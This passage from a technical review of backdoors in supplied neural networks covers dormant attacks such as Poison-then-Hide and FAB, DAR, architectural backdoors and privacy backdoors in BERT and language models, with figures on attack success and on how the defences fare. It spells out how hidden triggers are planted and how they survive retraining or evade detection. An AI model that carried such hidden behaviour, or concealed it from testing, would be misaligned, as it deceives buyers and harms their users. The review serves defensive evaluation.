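Chen and colleagues compared their own defence with others, including clean fine-tuning. They tried four attacks on five classification tasks, with the model giving its answer as text. The table averages their 20 results for Llama3-8B.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 24% | 50% |
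| Shrinking suspicious changes above the boundary | 10% | 81% |

Fine-tuning removed much of the backdoors' effect, but the loss of accuracy makes the result hard to interpret. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, clean accuracy after fine-tuning was 2% for one of the attacks. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Such a model would also seldom give the attacker's chosen answer, which may explain some of the fall in attack success.

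The loss was smaller on a generation task. When the subject of the prompt triggered the attack, instead of particular words, fine-tuning lowered clean performance from 97.5% to 79.5% on Llama3-8B and from 99% to 75% on Mistral-7B.

### What buyers of open-weight models retrain

The usual ways of adapting an open-weight model leave the supplier's upper layers in place. Some buyers use the model as delivered and change only the prompt. Others fine-tune all the weights, starting from the supplied values, as in the experiments above.

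Many train an adapter, which is cheaper. The common type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where W stays frozen and the buyer trains only the narrow matrices A and B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of width 16 adds 131,072 weights to the 16.8 million already there, or less than 1%. The adapter can change what the model does with a trigger, but it does not overwrite any of the supplier's weights.

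The choice of defence depends on which supplier the buyer distrusts. If the buyer distrusts a company that fine-tuned a trusted base model, the buyer can compare the fine-tuned weights with the base model's. Chen and colleagues designed their method as a service for this situation, and it takes five to ten minutes per model once the library of known backdoors is ready. The buyer could also download the base model and fine-tune it themselves, which avoids the supplier's changes but requires suitable training data. If the suspect part is a separate adapter, the buyer can delete it.

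None of this helps a buyer who distrusts the base model's developer, because the buyer has no clean version to compare with or return to. Kim's method needs no clean version, but the buyer has to know the trigger. If the trigger is unknown, the buyer is left with methods such as clean fine-tuning or a dummy backdoor, and neither works reliably on every backdoor researchers have tried.

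## Backdoors designed to outlast clean retraining

The latent backdoor and NeuBA are both designed to survive retraining, but they work only if part of the network stays close to its supplied state. More recent attacks avoid this weakness. Some become active only when the buyer fine-tunes the network, some use patterns that clean images already contain, and some alter the network's structure, which new weights can't overwrite.

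### Fine-tuning that activates a backdoor

In Poison-then-Hide (November 2026), Jin and colleagues plant a dormant backdoor in an image encoder. They first train the encoder to perform a task like the buyer's and to respond to a trigger, a faint pattern across the whole image. They then train it further to suppress the response, which returns when the buyer fine-tunes the encoder on clean images.

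In the first set of experiments, the attacker's images came from the same collections as the buyer's. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The last column shows the most successful earlier attack that targets a particular class.

| Encoder | Buyer's task | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after | Best earlier attack, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
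| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 7.2 | 54.1 | 97.4 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial photographs | 0.01 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 22.4 |
| CLIP | Aerial photographs | 6.1 | 60.4 | 95.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Tumours in tissue samples | 57.6 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| CLIP | Tumours in tissue samples | 12.9 | 73.3 | 99.3 | 59.9 |

The rates before fine-tuning are weak evidence of concealment because these networks couldn't yet do the buyer's task. ResNet-50, for example, classified only 2% of the aerial photographs correctly, about the same as random guessing among 45 classes. A real buyer would likewise have no working classifier to test until after the training that activates the backdoor.

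The tumour figures also overstate the effect, because even a network without a backdoor would score about 50% when the target is "no tumour". Poison-then-Hide had its clearest advantage on aerial photographs. Two earlier attacks did about as well on house numbers, and on tumours with ResNet-50.

That advantage held when the attacker prepared with one collection of aerial photographs and the buyer used another, UC Merced. Both collections include parking lots, the attacker's target. The table gives the stricter flip rate, in percent.

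| Attack | ResNet-50 | CLIP | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.5 | 48.9 | 39.7 |
| FAB | 17.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.3 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Latent backdoor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| NeuBA | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Jin and colleagues adapted FAB, a method for language models, to images. NeuBA's figures mean little here because they ran it as an attack that causes errors without aiming for a particular class.

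Poison-then-Hide had a smaller lead on tissue samples from a hospital absent from the buyer's training data. With ResNet-50, its flip rate was 72%, compared with 63% for Hibernated Backdoor.

### What the attacker has to foresee

Jin and colleagues think the backdoor survives largely because the encoder learns it together with a task like the buyer's. They saved copies of ResNet-50 at different stages while planting the backdoor. The copies responded to the trigger about equally well, but those that classified clean aerial photographs more accurately tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). Adi's watermarks similarly lasted longer when the network learned them along with its task. But learning the task is not enough. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% clean accuracy during planting, yet its attack success after fine-tuning was only 12%.

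It is unclear why fine-tuning brings the response back, and Jin and colleagues say their mathematical analysis doesn't explain it. The suppression may lie partly in the head the attacker used while hiding the backdoor, in which case a buyer who replaces that head would undo part of the hiding.

In one experiment, the attack depended on foreseeing the buyer's data. The attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers, and the flip rate was 45% when the buyer fine-tuned on those but 0.04% when the buyer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though both datasets had the same ten classes.

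The buyer's data can also include the images that the attacker poisoned. When it included all of them, with correct labels, attack success fell from nearly 100% to 0%. When it included a quarter or half of them, results varied widely between runs. A buyer can't deliberately include these images without knowing which ones the attacker used, but it could happen by chance if both use the same public collection.

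Otherwise, a large amount of clean data gave little protection. On house numbers, attack success was still 55% when the buyer had about 200 times as many images as the attacker. It was also 55% in a single run where the buyer trained an adapter with 2.5% of the parameters instead of the whole network. Jin and colleagues did not reinitialize any of the encoder's own layers, so their results don't show whether replacing its upper layers would remove the backdoor.

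### Seven defences

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 with aerial photographs, where attack success was 87% without a defence.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each class | Flagged none of 5 networks before fine-tuning and 1 of 5 after, for the wrong class |
| DECREE | Looks for a small patch that makes all images look alike | Flagged none |
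| Fine-Pruning | Removes inactive neurons | Before fine-tuning: attack success of 60% once tuned. After fine-tuning: 20%, but clean accuracy fell to 62% |
| MIMIC | Trains the network to imitate a cleaner encoder | Attack success below 4%, then 7% to 47% after further fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious inputs | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to resist it | Attack success of 82% after further fine-tuning |
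| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs a trigger from unrelated images, then repairs the network | Flagged all 5 CLIP networks and cut attack success to 2.2%, with 95% clean accuracy |

Testing a network right after a repair can mislead a buyer, because further training can raise attack success again. When MIMIC had a truly clean encoder to imitate, attack success was 0.3% right after the repair, but fine-tuning the repaired encoder for the task raised it to 20%. Fine-Pruning had the same problem. Pruning a finished classifier cut attack success to 20%, but the extra training needed to restore accuracy raised attack success to 48%.

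CLIP-Inspector worked, since 2.2% is about the rate expected without a backdoor. But the method is only for CLIP, and Jin and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for clean networks.

### Dormant behavior in language models

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, FAB, prepares a model by repeatedly simulating a user's fine-tuning, so that unwanted behavior appears in the tuned model but not in the released one.

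Most of their models then misbehave on ordinary prompts, without any trigger. One model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3% of harmful requests as delivered, and with 56% to 95% after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning also made a model without a backdoor less likely to refuse, but that model complied with only 11% to 43% of harmful requests.

They also built a version with a trigger. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B inserts a brand name into its answers if the prompt contains a certain keyword. The table gives the percentage of answers with the brand name.

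| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | After tuning on programming | After tuning on mathematics | After tuning on medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With keyword | 0.1 | 68.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 |
| Without keyword | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A buyer who tested the tuned model without the keyword would therefore still find almost nothing.

The attack by Gloaguen and colleagues appears fairly fragile, judging by their own results, although they call it robust to the user's choices. At the default settings, a version that inserts the brand name without a keyword did so in 13% to 44% of answers. Doubling the learning rate or cutting it to a fifth brought this below 5%, and training an adapter gave at most 9%. Tuning on general instructions did not activate the behavior. Still, an attacker who publishes a model for many users needs the attack to work on only some of them.

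The attack takes a lot of computing, so Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, even though its attack was not aimed at fine-tuning. Tuning on Wikipedia text activated the backdoor within 100 steps, with success rates of 93% to 95%. Tuning on programming examples raised the rate to 14% at most, and by step 400 it was back to 0%. Programming examples had worked best for Gloaguen's keyword version, so a buyer can't judge from the kind of data alone whether fine-tuning is safe. *All-in-One* does not establish which data reliably activate its backdoor.

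### Patterns that clean images already contain

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, published in October 2026, describes a backdoor method called DAR ("Discover-and-Relabel"). The backdoor uses a pattern that is common in clean images, unlike the separate channel in the worked example.

The supplier looks for a pattern shared by 3% to 5% of ordinary photographs and trains the network to give those photographs the attacker's label. The pattern is a small patch in a corner in one version and the coarse arrangement of light and color across the picture in the other. Anyone who knows the pattern can later add it to another photograph to get that label.

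The researchers tested whether the backdoor survives distillation into a new network using clean images. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

| Backdoor | Suspect ResNet-50 | New ResNet-18 | Suspect ResNet-18 | New half-width ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.1 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| Reflection | 97.7 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 1.0 |
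| Warped picture | 100.0 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 0.6 |
| Blended picture | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 0.1 |
| DAR, corner patch | 99.95 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| DAR, light and color | 100.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The new networks started with none of the suspect network's weights, yet they learned the DAR backdoors almost completely. The backdoors also transferred when the copy was a different kind of network, with attack success between 85% and 96% in two other designs, one of them a transformer.

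### Who labelled the clean images

The images in these experiments were clean, but the new network learned mainly from the suspect network's outputs for them. Suppose 3% of a buyer's 10,000 clean photographs contain the pattern. The suspect network gives about 300 photographs the attacker's label, so a network trained to imitate it learns from data mislabelled in much the same way as the supplier's.

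If the buyer checks the labels instead, a dog with the pattern is still labelled as a dog. The same 300 photographs then teach the network that the pattern doesn't determine the answer.

The networks in the experiments learned from both the suspect network's outputs, with a weight of 0.7, and the ordinary labels, with a weight of 0.3. When the researchers reduced the weight on the outputs to 0.5 for the half-width ResNet-18, attack success fell from 95% to 53% for the corner patch, but only from 99% to 95% for the light and color pattern. They did not train a copy on ordinary labels alone. Such a copy would start from random weights and never see the suspect network's outputs, so it would get nothing from the supplier.

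For the attack to work, the new network also has to learn about the attacker's target class. When the network was retrained on clean photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, attack success was at least 95% if the target was among them and 0% if it was not. The paper doesn't state whether a network retrained without the target class could still output it, and if it couldn't, the attack had no way to succeed.

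Fine-tuning the suspect network itself gave mixed results. The defender had 1% of the ImageNet training set, about 12,800 photographs.

| DAR version | Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner patch | ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 35.2% | 73.1% | 71.4% |
| Light and color | ResNet-50 | 100% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 69.1% |
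| Corner patch | ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 21.6% | 67.2% | 56.3% |
| Light and color | ResNet-18 | 100% | 3.0% | 68.2% | 54.7% |

At a rate of 3%, only about 380 of these photographs would contain the pattern, which may be too few to correct the network reliably. On ResNet-18, fine-tuning removed much more of the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points, so the fine-tuning probably damaged the network in general.

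Ordinary backdoors varied just as much under fine-tuning. On ResNet-50, it removed the warped-picture backdoor completely but left the blended-picture one at 99.9%, so these results don't show that DAR is harder to remove by fine-tuning than other backdoors. DAR's distinctive strength is against methods that use the suspect network as a teacher. Pang's method does this for classifiers and the original MIMIC does it for encoders, so DAR could plausibly defeat both, although the paper tests neither.

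### Backdoors in the network's structure

A supplier usually delivers the weights and a definition, the code that specifies the layers and how they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* shows that an attacker can put a backdoor in the definition. The altered network has an extra path, with no trainable weights, from the input image to a late layer. This path contributes almost nothing on ordinary images, but when the trigger is present it adds values large enough to overwhelm the normal features.

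On CIFAR-10, one such network correctly classified 80.2% of clean images but only 10.0% of images with a small checkerboard in the corner, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also took networks trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, one made by editing the weights disappeared after a single pass through the data, and the architectural backdoor remained. In the test with complete retraining on faces, one network identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

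With this design, the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the added values disrupt the features and the buyer's newly trained weights determine the result. To target a particular class, the attacker would need a structure that treats the classes differently, which would probably be easier to notice.

The extra path also has to bypass every trainable layer. Otherwise, training could cancel its effect if ordinary images sometimes activated it. An automated search for backdoored structures made of standard components found none that would survive training with ordinary images.

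Moving the cut makes no difference to an architectural backdoor, unless the buyer also writes new code for the part that contains the path.

A buyer can instead rebuild the network from a definition they have reviewed, such as the ResNet-50 code in a well-known library, and load only the supplier's weights into it. The extra path has no weights, so the supplier's weights should fit the standard design. This remedy follows from how the backdoor works, but the paper reports no test of it. It also does not remove backdoors in the weights, so the buyer would still have to retrain.

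If the supplier's design is new, there may be no standard version to rebuild from. The paper recommends rejecting any network with a direct path from the input to the output end, and checking other networks for unusual components. These checks are harder for networks designed by automated search, whose connections are often irregular even without a backdoor.

### A base network that stores the buyer's data

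A tampered network can also harm the buyer without giving any wrong answers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered an image transformer and BERT so that fine-tuning stores some of the buyer's training examples in the weights. The buyer adds a new linear layer and tunes the whole network as usual. Anyone who later gets the tuned weights can read out recognizable photographs or nearly complete sentences. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples this way.

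Clean data offer no protection, because the attacker wants the data themselves. The alterations lowered the networks' accuracy, but an attacker could compensate by starting with a better network. Feng and Tramèr did not test adapters.

An attacker who can only query the tuned network learns less. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could determine whether the buyer had trained on a particular example, but they recovered whole images only from a simple network. A buyer who fine-tunes an untrusted network on confidential records should therefore avoid publishing the resulting weights.

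Further training may not remove a backdoor either. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied a backdoor that lets an attacker extract a buyer's fine-tuning data from a language model. Training on the buyer's data did not weaken the backdoor and may have strengthened it.

### Testing after the last training run

Tests on the delivered network can catch a backdoor that is already active, but they don't replace tests after retraining. Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to evaluate security after fine-tuning instead of relying on published evaluations of the base model. The dormant behavior in their models appeared within a few hundred steps, so a buyer can run a first check early and with little compute.

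They also found two ways to expose the behavior without fine-tuning. In the version that inserts a brand name without needing a keyword, the name appeared in 0.3% of answers as delivered. It appeared in 92% when they compressed the weights to 4 bits, and in up to 99% when they added random noise to them. Compressing to 8 bits did not expose it. Both methods are less useful against a backdoor with a keyword, because the buyer would still have to include the keyword in a test prompt to see the effect.

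A buyer who updates the network regularly has to repeat the tests after each update, because passing once is weak evidence that the next version is clean. In Jin's experiments, fine-tuning raised attack success again in networks that had seemed clean after a repair.
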